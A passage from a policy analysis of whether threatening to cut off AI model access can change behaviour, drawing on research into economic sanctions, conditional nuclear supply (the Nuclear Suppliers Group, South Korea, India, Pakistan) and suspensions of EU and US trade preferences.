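Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions, each of which concerns part of the inequality C < (d·r − f)·(V − S).

1. Do threats change behaviour at all? That depends on whether C is small enough, for the commitments people care about, to be outweighed by any loss a sender can threaten. Two weeks after the June order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress sees this as the order having its intended effect, though OpenAI may simply have wanted good relations with a powerful customer. A count of cut-offs would miss the case entirely, because OpenAI never lost access to anything, a distortion known as a selection effect.

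2. Does the target have a substitute? Here the dispute is over S, and over how fast it rises compared with V. The answer probably differs between countries in an awkward way. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, discuss an American scheme for selling AI to other countries, which could attach conditions such as customer verification and cybersecurity. They note that the markets where China is a credible alternative are also those where governments most want to hedge.

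3. Can the sender detect breaches and punish them reliably? The terms are d and r. R Street doubts the first for rules based on nationality, since an inspector can check a chip's serial number but a model's user can hide behind a VPN or pass its answers to someone else. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, doubt the second. Export controls cost American firms sales, so the firms lobby against them and policy swings between strict and lax. During the Cold War the government could keep industry on its side, partly because it paid for most research: 65 percent of American research and development spending in 1960, against 19 percent in 2024. They propose tax credits for the affected industries, which would make it cheaper for a government to keep its word.

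4. Does compliance earn anything? If complying doesn't make access safer, f stays high and the incentive to comply shrinks. When the European Union joined Pax Silica, its chief digital official asked above all for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models. He went home without even an informal promise, Reiners reports. The Union had not conceded much either, having received informal assurances that it would not have to copy American controls on chip exports. Reiners wants Washington to offer the guarantee anyway, to give Europeans less reason to leave.

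## What economic sanctions show about threats and cut-offs

Governments have threatened one another with the loss of trade, aid and loans for over a century, and political scientists have counted the results. No comparable record exists for access to AI models. The counts are mainly evidence about whether threats change behaviour at all. They put the success rate between 4 and 56 percent, depending on how one defines a sanction and a success.

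### A third of cases, or five

The best-known count of economic sanctions is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007). It covers 174 episodes that began between 1914 and 2000. These make up 204 cases because some episodes had several targets or goals.

Hufbauer and colleagues gave each case two marks from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two and counted 9 or more as a success, so a case needs at least a 3 on both. The sanctions against apartheid South Africa scored 4 × 3 = 12. In Haiti, the military ruler lost power, which earned a 4, but the sanctions had driven desperate migrants towards the United States, and their contribution got a 1. The case therefore scored 4 and counts as a failure.

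By this test, 70 of the 204 cases (34 percent) succeeded. The test is lenient, because a 9 means only that the sender achieved part of its goal and that sanctions helped substantially. The scores also depend on judgement, although Hufbauer and colleagues relied on earlier scholars' accounts to limit their own bias. According to the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000), optimists and sceptics about sanctions both cite the 34 percent. Optimists point out that it is higher than sceptics had claimed, while sceptics doubt the figure and find it unimpressive even if it is right.

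Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined an earlier edition of the same data, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases, and rejected 35 of the 40. Direct or indirect use of force had settled 18 of those 35. In 8 he found no evidence that the target had made the concession, 6 were not economic sanctions by his definition, and 3 were impossible to judge. That leaves 5 successes, or 4 percent of the 115 cases.

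Pape's definition is narrow. It covers only economic pressure meant to change a government's political behaviour. He leaves out trade disputes, and also economic warfare, which tries to weaken an enemy's armed forces whether or not the enemy changes its mind. (Economic warfare is close to what the earlier sections call incapacitation.)

Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, continued the debate in the journal International Security, and Pape answered with *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. In the 2007 edition, Hufbauer and colleagues kept the broader test and said explicitly that sanctions can count as a success without having determined the outcome. Some of their own numbers support Pape, though. Of the nine successes they count against hostile targets, seven involved military force or the threat of it.

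Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions help, while Pape asks whether they can succeed without military force. A developer that closes an API has no military force to use, so Pape's question seems closer to the AI case. But Pape accepts that economic pressure can be useful in purely economic disputes, and calls its use there routine. A demand that a tutoring app add age checks is much more like a trade dispute than like an order to withdraw from conquered territory.

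### Why the successes are hard to see

In almost all of these cases, the sender carried out its threat. Only 11 of the 174 episodes in the 2007 book ended with a threat alone, and the threat succeeded in 9 of those. A selection effect would produce this pattern.

Suppose a sender threatens 100 targets with sanctions. Sixty give in because complying would hurt them less than the sanctions would. The other 40 refuse. The sender backs down against 10 of them and sanctions the remaining 30. Six of those 30 had thought the threat was a bluff, and they concede once the sanctions start to hurt. The other 24 keep refusing because complying would be worse for them than the sanctions are.

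| How the dispute went | Cases | Target conceded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender only threatened | 70 | 60 | 86% |
| The sender imposed sanctions | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| All threats | 100 | 66 | 66% |

A study of only imposed sanctions would find that they work 20 percent of the time, although the sender got its way in 66 of the table's 100 disputes. A sender still has to impose sanctions when threats fail. The 60 targets that gave in to threats did so because they expected the sender to act, and if it stopped acting, later targets would have no reason to comply.

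According to the theory in Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), sanctions hurt both sides, so both would do better to settle before they are imposed. If each side knew how determined the other was, and they could compromise, the sender would either get a concession or make no threat, and sanctions would never be imposed. Sanctions happen when one side misjudges the other's resolve, when neither trusts the other to keep a bargain, or when the demand allows no compromise.

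To test this, Drezner needed disputes in which outsiders could see the threats. He used 195 cases in which the United States demanded changes to another country's trade, labour or environmental rules, because American law sets out a formal procedure for making such threats. He counted a case as a success only if the target was seen carrying out its promise, for example by enforcing a new law.

| What the United States wanted | Success after a threat alone | Success after sanctions |
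|---|---|---|
| Lower trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Core labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environmental protection | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The difference for trade barriers could be chance, since it just misses even a loose test of statistical significance. In the environmental cases, sanctions worked about half the time, and many of the targets gave in within days, apparently because they had just learned that the threat was real. These targets resemble the six in the invented table that mistook the threat for a bluff.

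*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes TIES, the largest dataset to include threats. In 567 of its 1,412 cases, the sender threatened sanctions but never imposed them. The target gave in partly or completely in 27 percent of all cases, or 38 percent of those with a known outcome. Counting negotiated settlements as successes too raises these figures to 41 and 56 percent. The 56 percent is generous, because the sender usually gives something up in a settlement as well.

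TIES also allows a rough check on the selection effect. On the generous definition, Morgan and colleagues found 262 successes at the threat stage and 314 after the sender had imposed sanctions. That is 46 percent of the 567 cases with threats alone and 37 percent of the 845 cases with sanctions, counting every unknown outcome as a failure. Threats still do better, but the gap is 9 percentage points, against 25 in Drezner's data. TIES includes disputes over security and human rights as well as regulation, and many threats that the sender let drop, since the coders close a case after a year without news of it. So the selection effect looks real, but probably not large enough to make sanctions a reliable tool.

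None of these figures proves that a threat caused a concession, because some governments would have changed course anyway. Hufbauer and colleagues call the nine threats they count as successful "easy victories" over targets that were probably already inclined to give way. Drezner points out that senders may not make threats they expect to fail, which would make threats look more effective than they are. He also notes that some targets may behave well to avoid being threatened at all, which would make threats look less effective. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

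### What goes with success

Sanctions succeed most often when the demand is small. In the 2007 book, 51 percent of cases succeeded when the sender wanted something modest, such as the release of a political prisoner. The rate was about 30 percent for changing a regime, weakening a country's armed forces or forcing another major change of policy, and 21 percent for stopping a minor military adventure. The simple model of a threat predicts that small demands do better, because a bigger demand raises C, what the target loses by complying.

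The cost to the target matters too. Excluding Iraq, an extreme case, successful sanctions cost their targets an average of 3.3 percent of national income, against 1.6 percent for failures. The target's dependence on trade with the sender mattered much less. The sender accounted for 33 percent of the target's trade in the successes and 29 percent in the failures. This may be because trade with the sender is something like V in the model, while the target loses only V − S when that trade ends.

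When the League of Nations restricted trade with Italy in 1935 over its invasion of Abyssinia, Italy got by on stockpiles, substitutes and gold sales, and lost an estimated 1.7 percent of its income. The League had also exempted oil, partly because it feared pushing Italy towards Germany.

Hufbauer and colleagues advise countries to impose severe sanctions immediately. In the cases they studied, sanctions that succeeded lasted 4.4 years on average and those that failed lasted 8.4, and slow escalation gives the target time to find new suppliers and allies. But sanctions also tend to last longer because they are failing, so the difference in length can't show how much speed helps. The advice is hard to reconcile with warnings and proportionate penalties, since a start-up given thirty days' notice can use the time either to build the age checks or to move to another model.

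The two datasets give different results on joint action. In TIES, 51 percent of multilateral efforts succeeded against 31 percent of unilateral ones, counting only concessions by the target as success. In the 2007 book, international cooperation averaged 2.1 on a four-point scale in both successes and failures. Senders look for partners mainly when their goals are ambitious, so coalitions take on the harder cases. For the most ambitious goals, cooperation was higher in successes than in failures, averaging 2.9 against 2.4 where the sender wanted to weaken a country's armed forces and 2.5 against 1.8 for other major policy changes.

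Neither comparison is between otherwise similar disputes with and without partners, so the benefit of acting together is uncertain. Coordination also takes work. Sabatini and Isard (2025), writing for the British think tank Chatham House, describe how the many sanctions from different jurisdictions make enforcement hard for governments and businesses.

A coalition can also fail because a country outside it makes up the target's losses. Researchers call such a country a black knight. Targets had a black knight in 23 percent of the failures and 11 percent of the successes. Cases with a black knight lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with less than six for those without one.

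These are mostly comparisons of averages. In regressions that consider several factors together, Hufbauer and colleagues found the strongest evidence for four: the difficulty of the demand, the target's type of government, its relations with the sender, and the cost to the target. Several others that they believe matter were not statistically significant.

### Why enemies concede least

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) begins with two cases. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations imposed sanctions that cost Iraq about half its national income. Iraq did not withdraw until a military coalition drove it out. A year later, the United States delayed and then refused $10 billion in loan guarantees to Israel to make it stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused a freeze and lost the 1992 election, which American and Israeli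 officials attributed partly to this dispute. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to the freeze and got the guarantees.

The milder threat, made by one country and without military force behind it, got the larger concession. Drezner's explanation is that a government that expects many more conflicts with the sender will worry that giving in now will weaken it in all of them. It may hand over something useful, and it will look willing to yield to pressure. A friendly government expects fewer conflicts, so it can concentrate on the immediate harm from the sanctions and from the concession.

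The earlier model can include this. If the target expects e future disputes and would lose L in each by conceding now, it complies when C + e·L is less than the threatened loss. In the original example, C was 1 and the threatened loss was 1.2. With L = 0.1, a friend that expects one more dispute would lose 1.1 in total by conceding, so it complies. An enemy that expects five would lose 1.5, so it refuses, although the demand and the threat are the same.

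The paradox in Drezner's title is that senders are more willing to threaten enemies but tend to get more from threatening friends. Like the target, a sender cares more about relative strength and reputation when it expects more conflict, so it accepts costly sanctions against enemies and gets little for them. It threatens a friend only when the friend would suffer far more than it would.

The 2007 book's figures fit this theory. Sanctions succeeded in 46 percent of cases where sender and target had been on cordial terms, 33 percent where relations had been neutral, and 19 percent where they had been hostile. Sanctions against hostile targets also succeeded least often within four of the five kinds of demand, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise simply because senders ask less of their friends. The exception was attempts to weaken a country's armed forces, a group that includes the world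 wars. Friends may still differ from enemies in other ways that make them concede, such as receiving more aid that the sender can withdraw.

Iraq is a poor test of whether severe economic harm is enough to make a government comply. After the Gulf War, the Security Council extended the sanctions until Iraq met further demands, including disclosing its weapons programmes and paying reparations. It also became clear that the US government wanted Saddam Hussein out of power. A ruler who expects sanctions to last until he loses power has no assurance that complying will end them, so he has very little reason to meet the other demands.

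### When the target or its ruler gains

In 1948 Stalin tried to force Yugoslavia to obey him again, and by the middle of 1949 the Soviet bloc had cut almost all economic ties with it. More than half of Yugoslavia's trade had been with the bloc, but by 1954 more than 80 percent was with the United States and Western Europe. The rupture cost Yugoslavia an estimated 3.6 percent of its national income a year. Hufbauer and colleagues calculate that, with about $1 billion in Western aid, it still ended up better off by 2.5 percent of its income. Stalin lost influence over Yugoslavia to his rivals, and Hufbauer and colleagues gave the case the lowest possible score for success.

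Sanctions can also make a target more defiant at home. In 1967 the sociologist Johan Galtung studied the sanctions on Rhodesia, whose white-minority government had declared independence from Britain. The economy adapted, people got used to shortages or made money by evading the sanctions, and the government used the hardship to rally support. Galtung criticised what he called the naive theory of sanctions, in which hardship turns the public against its leader, who then gives in.

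Pape expects much the same of most modern states. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than obey foreigners, and even unpopular rulers can often shift the burden onto their opponents. Drezner thought the sanctions on Iraq had, if anything, strengthened Saddam Hussein's hold on power.

This evidence shows that rallying can happen, but not how often it does. It also doesn't show how much of a ruler's support is due to the sanctions, because nobody can observe Iraq in the 1990s without them. The Rhodesian case also looks different over a longer period. Hufbauer and colleagues later gave it a 12, a clear success, with an estimated cost of 13 percent of national income. By the end the government was also fighting a guerrilla war, so it is hard to say what the sanctions contributed. Still, Galtung was describing the sanctions' early years, and a judgement made then would have missed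 how the episode ended.

The sender can lose customers it never targeted. Hufbauer and colleagues warn that sanctions may lead all of a sender's trading partners to look for other suppliers and may give its exporters a reputation for unreliability. They did not measure this loss across their cases because much of it consists of sales that exporters would have made years later. The success rates therefore leave out a loss that is important in the argument over AI access.

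### From trade to AI access

The selection effect should apply to AI with little change, since a developer's count of closed accounts, like a list of imposed sanctions, leaves out the threats that worked without being carried out. Keeping demands small is probably also important for AI, since its importance depends only on the target comparing what it would lose by complying with what it would lose by refusing.

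Sanctions on finance alone succeeded in 36 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for sanctions on trade alone. Hufbauer and colleagues give two reasons to expect this difference. A few large institutions provide most finance, which makes it easier for governments to monitor, and a ban on goods raises their price, which rewards smugglers. API access resembles finance in this respect, because a few companies supply the best models and can see the requests they receive, whereas chips are goods that people can smuggle. The comparison is only suggestive, because most of the financial cases involved cuts in aid to poor countries, which often had no other source of funds.

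Other findings apply to states but not to most companies. A software firm has no nation to rally, and its managers can't shift the loss onto political opponents. It is also less likely to fear that one concession to its supplier will weaken it for years, unless the supplier is also a competitor. The sanctions paradox matters most for plans aimed at rival powers. If it holds for AI, American threats to withdraw models will work better on allies than on China, the country many advocates most want to constrain. Withdrawing models from a rival would mainly serve to deny it a capability.

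Sanctions also work more slowly than API cut-offs. TIES cases with a known end lasted 2.4 years on average, and sanctions against a whole economy may take years to have their full effect. Revoking API access does harm within hours, but a competing model can catch up within months. Sanctions data can't show whether a threat works better when the harm comes this quickly and the target can also find a replacement this soon.

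Better evidence would start with a record of every warning a developer sends, including those that never lead to a cut-off. For each warning, the record should show what the developer demanded and by when, whether the customer complied before the deadline, whether the developer then acted, and whether it restored access after a late correction. TIES already codes much of this for states, including how specific the threat was and how committed the sender seemed. Its compilers had to reconstruct many threats from newspaper archives, but a developer can use its own files.

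Even a complete record would not show whether threats cause compliance, because a customer who complies after a warning might have complied after a polite reminder. For minor breaches, a developer could test this by sending a randomly chosen half of the customers in breach a reminder of the rule, and the other half the same reminder with a date on which their access will end unless they comply. If more of the second group complied, the threat would have caused the difference. Nobody can run that experiment on governments, or safely on customers who are building weapons. For those cases, researchers would have to compare similar disputes with and without a threat. They would also need access to private threats, which Drezner notes both sides usually prefer to keep secret.

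## What nuclear supply shows about conditional access to technology

Like an AI model, nuclear technology has many peaceful uses, but a buyer could also put it to dangerous ones. Withholding it is therefore a closer parallel to revoking model access than most economic sanctions, which withhold ordinary goods or money. Suppliers have sold nuclear technology with conditions attached since the 1950s, and O'Keefe's Chips for Peace borrows loosely from that arrangement.

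### Fuel and reactors in exchange for inspections

Most countries that want nuclear power buy reactors and fuel from abroad. As a condition of sale, they promise to use them peacefully and accept safeguards, which are records of nuclear material and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that help reveal whether any material is missing. If a buyer breaks the terms, the supplier can stop deliveries.

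Suppliers worry most about enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or, if taken further, into bomb material. Reprocessing used fuel extracts plutonium, which can also go into a bomb. A country that learns to enrich uranium gets closer to a weapon and also needs less foreign fuel.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept safeguards. Article 4 guarantees their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Miller (2017) notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that this right can include enrichment and reprocessing, so a country can get close to a bomb without breaking the treaty.

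India's nuclear test in 1974 persuaded the United States that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was not enough. The main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. They published their first conditions of supply in 1978 but did not meet regularly until 1991, according to the group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?* In 1992 the group began to require full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's peaceful nuclear facilities, including those it built itself. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies* (2011), the group added a guideline in 2011 against selling enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries outside the NPT or in breach of it.

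The United States had adopted the full-scope rule much earlier, in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The Act also lists conduct that ends American nuclear exports (*42 USC 2158*). A country that is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state loses supply if the president finds that it has exploded a nuclear device, ended IAEA safeguards or materially violated them. It also loses supply if the president finds that it has done work directly relevant to making a bomb, unless it is making enough progress towards stopping that work. This exception gives a country a reason to stop, because it can then keep its supply.

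The Act, *Public Law 95-242* (1978), also promised that the United States would be a reliable supplier to countries with effective non-proliferation policies. Buyers had reason to doubt that promise. American firms supplied about 90 percent of the reactors in the western world until 1971, according to Squassoni's *The 1978 Nuclear Nonproliferation Act*. But in June 1974 the American government stopped taking orders for enriched fuel and made some existing contracts conditional, because its plants could not meet demand. A reorganisation then halted fuel exports for nine months. Brazil promptly arranged to buy a complete fuel cycle from West Germany, including enrichment and reprocessing, and European countries felt vindicated in building their own enrichment plants. The interruptions gave buyers who had done nothing wrong a reason to improve their substitutes.

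### What Miller found

American nonproliferation policy looks like a failure if judged by the sanctions it imposed. Once a weapons programme had begun, sanctions succeeded in 3 of 22 cases (14 percent), according to Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann cites this count in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of the book.

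Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that a selection effect hides most of the sanctions' successes. Governments consider what they would lose before starting a nuclear weapons programme, and those that depend heavily on the United States and believe the threat of sanctions never start. The governments that do start tend to have little to lose, so sanctions fall mainly on countries that can withstand them.

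Miller tested this using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American non-proliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. If the argument is right, behaviour should have changed in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made sanctions much more likely. From then on, countries that depended on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and only relatively insulated governments did so. Nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did in the following three decades or so, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*.

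In the simple model, the laws raised r, the chance of punishment after detection. Sanctions could still stop a programme already under way if the target had underestimated either r or the harm sanctions would cause. South Korea and Taiwan had both started their programmes before Congress passed the laws.

Two other changes in the same decade could each have reduced the number of new programmes. In the roundtable, Fuhrmann points out that the NPT had only recently come into force, and Julia Macdonald that the Suppliers Group was just starting. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was already in force. He adds that supply controls should have restrained every country, yet since the late 1970s it is the countries firmly aligned with the United States that have started no programmes. The second reply is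 stronger because it explains which countries stopped as well as when.

Miller's book measures dependence by trade, aid and the presence of American troops. A country that hosts American troops has more to lose from sanctions, but it is also better protected and so has less need for a bomb. That protection can't easily explain the change in the late 1970s, since many of the troops had been there for decades, but it may account for part of the difference between dependent countries and the rest. Miller also concedes that he had few records of what target governments were thinking. His study is good evidence that a credible threat can deter, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The threats he studied were to cut off economic and military support, which most of these countries needed far more than reactor fuel.

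### South Korea and Taiwan

Both countries began nuclear power programmes in the 1970s, shortly after starting to work on weapons. Power stations gave them a reason to buy nuclear technology, but also made them dependent on American fuel and equipment.

Taiwan imported more than 80 percent of its energy, mostly as oil, and was counting on nuclear power to replace much of it. When officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about the nuclear programme, most argued that Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear plants would soon produce half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

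South Korea had arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to cut off nuclear supplies, which would have wrecked South Korea's plans for energy independence, and Canada threatened to withhold power reactors unless South Korea gave up the plant. The French contract was eventually abandoned. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

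The pressure on South Korea worked in two ways. Losing the French plant made it harder for the country to obtain plutonium even if it still wanted a bomb, and the threat to its civil nuclear supplies gave it a reason to stop wanting one. Jacob (2023), in a dissertation on four weapons programmes including Taiwan's, distinguishes sanctions that limit a country's resources from those that change its motives, which is close to the distinction between incapacitation and coercion.

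But Miller says that threats to withdraw military protection and aid also played a key role in both cases. For a government facing a hostile neighbour, giving up a bomb is a very large concession (a high C in the model). A company that can withdraw only an AI model cannot also threaten to withdraw anything comparable to military protection.

### India and Pakistan

The plutonium for India's 1974 test came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking its promise. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. By then Indian engineers knew the Canadian technology well. They finished a power reactor that Canada had been helping to build, and went on to build more of a similar design.

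The American cut-off was slower. India's Tarapur power station used American fuel, but India refused the full-scope safeguards that the 1978 Act required. The Act delayed this requirement by up to two years, and President Carter used waivers to keep fuel shipments going. Squassoni dates the cut-off to 1980. Tarapur never had to shut down for lack of fuel, because France, then China and later Russia supplied it.

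The 1992 rule eventually had more effect. Most suppliers now demanded full-scope safeguards, so India ran short of uranium and had to operate some of its other reactors far below capacity. But the US Congress waived the full-scope requirement for India in 2006 and approved a nuclear cooperation agreement in 2008, although India had tested more weapons in 1998 and had never joined the NPT.

When India negotiated the agreement, it had the Tarapur cutoff in mind and obtained American promises to help it build a strategic fuel reserve and to find other suppliers if the United States ever stopped deliveries again. In the model's terms, the United States agreed to raise S, the value of India's best substitute, which weakened any future American threat to stop deliveries.

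Pakistan's case shows that a country may waive its own sanctions when another goal becomes more urgent. American pressure helped end France's contract to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, but American sanctions in 1977 and 1978 failed to stop the weapons programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army, so it waived sanctions and provided military aid while the programme continued. In the early 1980s, China supplied Pakistan with enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs, and Pakistan tested its own weapons in 1998.

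If the sender in the original example waives half of its penalties, r falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The threatened loss then falls from 1.2 to (0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1) × 4 = 0.4, well below the cost of complying. A law that makes punishment automatic therefore loses much of its value once targets learn when to expect a waiver. Andrew Coe suggests in the roundtable that rewards failed with Pakistan for a similar reason, since Pakistan expected to receive them whether or not it stopped.

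South Africa's leaders believed that giving up their nuclear weapons programme would not end the sanctions against the country, because the sanctions were also a response to apartheid. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful relief for countries that comply, and sometimes lifting sanctions imposed over other disputes too. The same would apply to an AI supplier that cut off a customer over safety while also having a commercial dispute with it.

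### How far the comparison holds

Supplying a technology can help the supplier detect misuse. Miller compared 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of weapons programmes in 15 countries. The assessments underestimated a programme's progress 15 percent of the time when the country had a power reactor or one under construction, and 52 percent of the time when it didn't. Reactors are easy to watch, purchases from foreign firms leave traces, and both usually come with safeguards. This supports the earlier worry that cutting off a customer makes its next breach harder to detect.

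However, contact with the target did not make the assessments much more accurate. They overestimated progress in 48 percent of cases with a power reactor, compared with 15 percent without one. In the model, more contact may raise both d, the chance of detection, and f, the risk to targets that comply. The sample covers only declassified documents, which may not be typical.

Other features of nuclear supply are harder to reproduce with AI.

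| | Nuclear fuel | Access to a hosted model | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a cut-off | Reactors run until the fuel and any reserves are gone | The model stops answering at once | Chips already delivered keep working |
| Who can supply it | Twelve countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor in 2017 | A few developers, but anyone can copy an open-weight substitute | Very few firms make the most advanced chips |
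| What a checker can measure | The amount and enrichment of uranium | The requests that customers send | The number and location of chips, and perhaps their use |

Eleven of the twelve fuel-producing countries belonged to the Suppliers Group, so an agreement among governments could cover nearly the whole market. Uranium also can't be copied, so a supplier that replaces a lost fuel supply has to deliver more every time the reactor needs refuelling, as France, China and Russia did for Tarapur. An AI developer has to publish a model's weights only once.

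Breaches are also easier to define in the nuclear case. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, even if India disputed what to call it. A developer's promise to test a model "adequately" sets no clear threshold, because one company might run ten tests where another runs a hundred. But nuclear suppliers turned the general demand not to build a bomb into narrower ones that inspectors could check without waiting for an explosion, such as opening every peaceful facility to safeguards. AI suppliers could do the same by requiring a customer or developer to admit an auditor, report incidents by a deadline or keep records of its tests. Both sides would know when someone had broken these rules, although compliance would not prove that a model was safe.

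### Chips are a closer match

Supporters of the comparison can reply that it was always mainly about chips. Chips are scarce physical goods that can't be downloaded, and inspectors can count them. A coalition of chip-making countries would therefore resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group much more than a coalition of model developers would.

This reply is largely right about supply, but a chip is more like a reactor than like fuel. Reactor fuel must be replaced regularly, which gives the supplier new chances to refuse, whereas a chip works for years after delivery. Withholding new chips therefore mainly limits how fast a target's computing power can grow. The chips that Aarne and Petrie propose would be more like fuel if their owners had to keep renewing the licences.

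Physics also sets a minimum amount of plutonium or enriched uranium needed to make a bomb, whereas the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls as methods improve. A restriction on chips that is strict enough today could therefore be too loose in a few years. Counting chips helps most with commitments about computing power, such as a ceiling on the size of training runs, and would reveal much less about whether a developer had tested a model properly before releasing it.

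## What happened when trade preferences were suspended

Since the 1970s, rich countries have charged reduced or zero tariffs on many goods from developing countries, under schemes called trade preferences. They can suspend these preferences to put pressure on a government that, for example, represses trade unions or tortures prisoners. This is milder than a nuclear supplier's refusal to sell a reactor, because the country can still export its goods. The importer pays the normal tariff, which is 12 percent for most clothes entering the European Union.

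These schemes have published conditions and a way for suspended countries to regain their preferences, so they are a fairly good test of the rule-based withdrawal that several critics of the June order would accept for AI.

### How the EU and the United States suspend preferences

The EU's generalised scheme of preferences (GSP) has three levels. The standard level cuts tariffs for lower-income countries. GSP+ removes most tariffs for vulnerable countries that ratify and carry out a list of conventions on human rights, labour, the environment and good governance. Everything But Arms gives the least developed countries duty-free access to the EU market for everything except weapons.

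A new law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1395* (2026), takes over from the 2012 rules on January 1, 2027. It will cover 65 countries, according to the European Commission's *New Generalised Scheme of Preferences approved for application in 2027* (2026). The Commission, which is the EU's executive, normally has to go through these steps to withdraw preferences:

1. It publishes a notice giving its grounds.
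2. It monitors the country for six months, during which the country can cooperate at any time.
3. It sends the country a report within the next three months, and the country has up to a month to comment.
4. It decides within six months of the end of monitoring, after analysing the likely social and economic effects.
5. The withdrawal starts six months after the decision, and the Commission can cancel it if the country fixes the problem first.

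A country can therefore have 18 months between the notice and the first extra tariff. A new urgent procedure shortens this to about eight months for exceptionally grave violations. The Commission can limit the withdrawal to certain products and can restore the preferences once its reasons for withdrawing them no longer apply.

With such a slow procedure, the EU should rarely punish a compliant country by mistake, which keeps f low in the simple model. But the new law also lets the EU withdraw preferences for reasons that have little to do with how a government treats its own people. It can suspend them if a country persistently fails to take back citizens who are in the EU illegally. The normal tariff on rice from Cambodia or Myanmar also returns automatically if imports exceed their ten-year average by more than 45 percent, so Cambodia could lose its discount on rice even if it met every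 human rights demand.

The United States has its own GSP, which Congress created in 1974 and tied to workers' rights in 1984. Unions and other groups can petition the US Trade Representative, the government's trade office, to review a country. The president decides, and must give 60 days' notice before ending a country's benefits. The African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA) of 2000 adds duty-free access for more than 1,800 products from eligible African countries, and the president regularly reviews which countries qualify. Neither scheme has a timetable like the EU's, and a review can last for years.

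The American schemes also keep expiring. GSP lapsed before 10 of its 14 renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generalized System of Preferences (GSP)*. It expired again at the end of 2020 and had not been renewed by April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Generalized System of Preferences (GSP)*. AGOA lapsed in September 2025. Congress renewed it in February 2026 through the end of the year, and in early September President Trump signed an extension to the end of 2028, according to allAfrica's *Okonjo-Iweala, US Lawmakers Excited As Donald Trump Signs Bill for Two-Year Extension* (2026).

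While a trade preference scheme is lapsed, a country's exports face the normal tariff however well it treats its workers. The threat of suspension then matters only to a government that expects Congress to renew the scheme. Congress usually refunds the tariffs afterwards, but the refund goes to importers and doesn't reopen factories that closed in the meantime.

### Nine suspensions

| Country | Sender | Main complaint | Lost | Restored |
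|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | EU | Forced labour | 1997 | 2013 |
| Belarus | EU | Repression of independent unions | 2007 | No |
| Madagascar | US (AGOA) | Coup | 2010 | 2014 |
| Sri Lanka | EU (GSP+) | Torture and other abuses | 2010 | 2017 |
| Bangladesh | US (GSP) | Labour rights and factory safety | 2013 | Not before GSP lapsed in 2020 |
| Eswatini | US (AGOA) | Restrictions on unions and protest | 2015 | 2018 |
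| Cambodia | EU (some products) | Ban on the main opposition party, and other abuses | 2020 | No |
| Ethiopia | US (AGOA) | Abuses in the Tigray war | 2022 | Not by December 2025 |
| Gabon | US (AGOA) | Coup | 2024 | 2026 |

Five of the nine countries got their preferences back, but it would be a mistake to count all five as successes for suspension.

Myanmar's generals began handing power to a nominally civilian government in 2011, fourteen years after the EU suspended the country's trade preferences. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that oversees labour conventions, found progress on forced labour in 2012, and the EU restored the preferences the next year. Western governments had also imposed much broader sanctions, so the suspension probably explains little of the change.

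Myanmar's army seized power again in 2021, and an ILO inquiry reported in 2023 that it was using forced labour. This time the European Union has left the country's duty-free access in place. Myanmar now has a large clothing industry that sells to Europe, so withdrawing access would hurt far more than it did in 1997, which may be why the EU has been reluctant to do it. In the model, r can fall as V − S rises.

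Belarus had little to lose, because its main exports to Europe included oil products and potash, which faced low tariffs or none even without the preferences. Independent unions, however, were a potential threat to President Lukashenko's rule. He did not give way, even with six months between the decision and the first extra tariff. The new EU law keeps the withdrawal in force nearly twenty years later.

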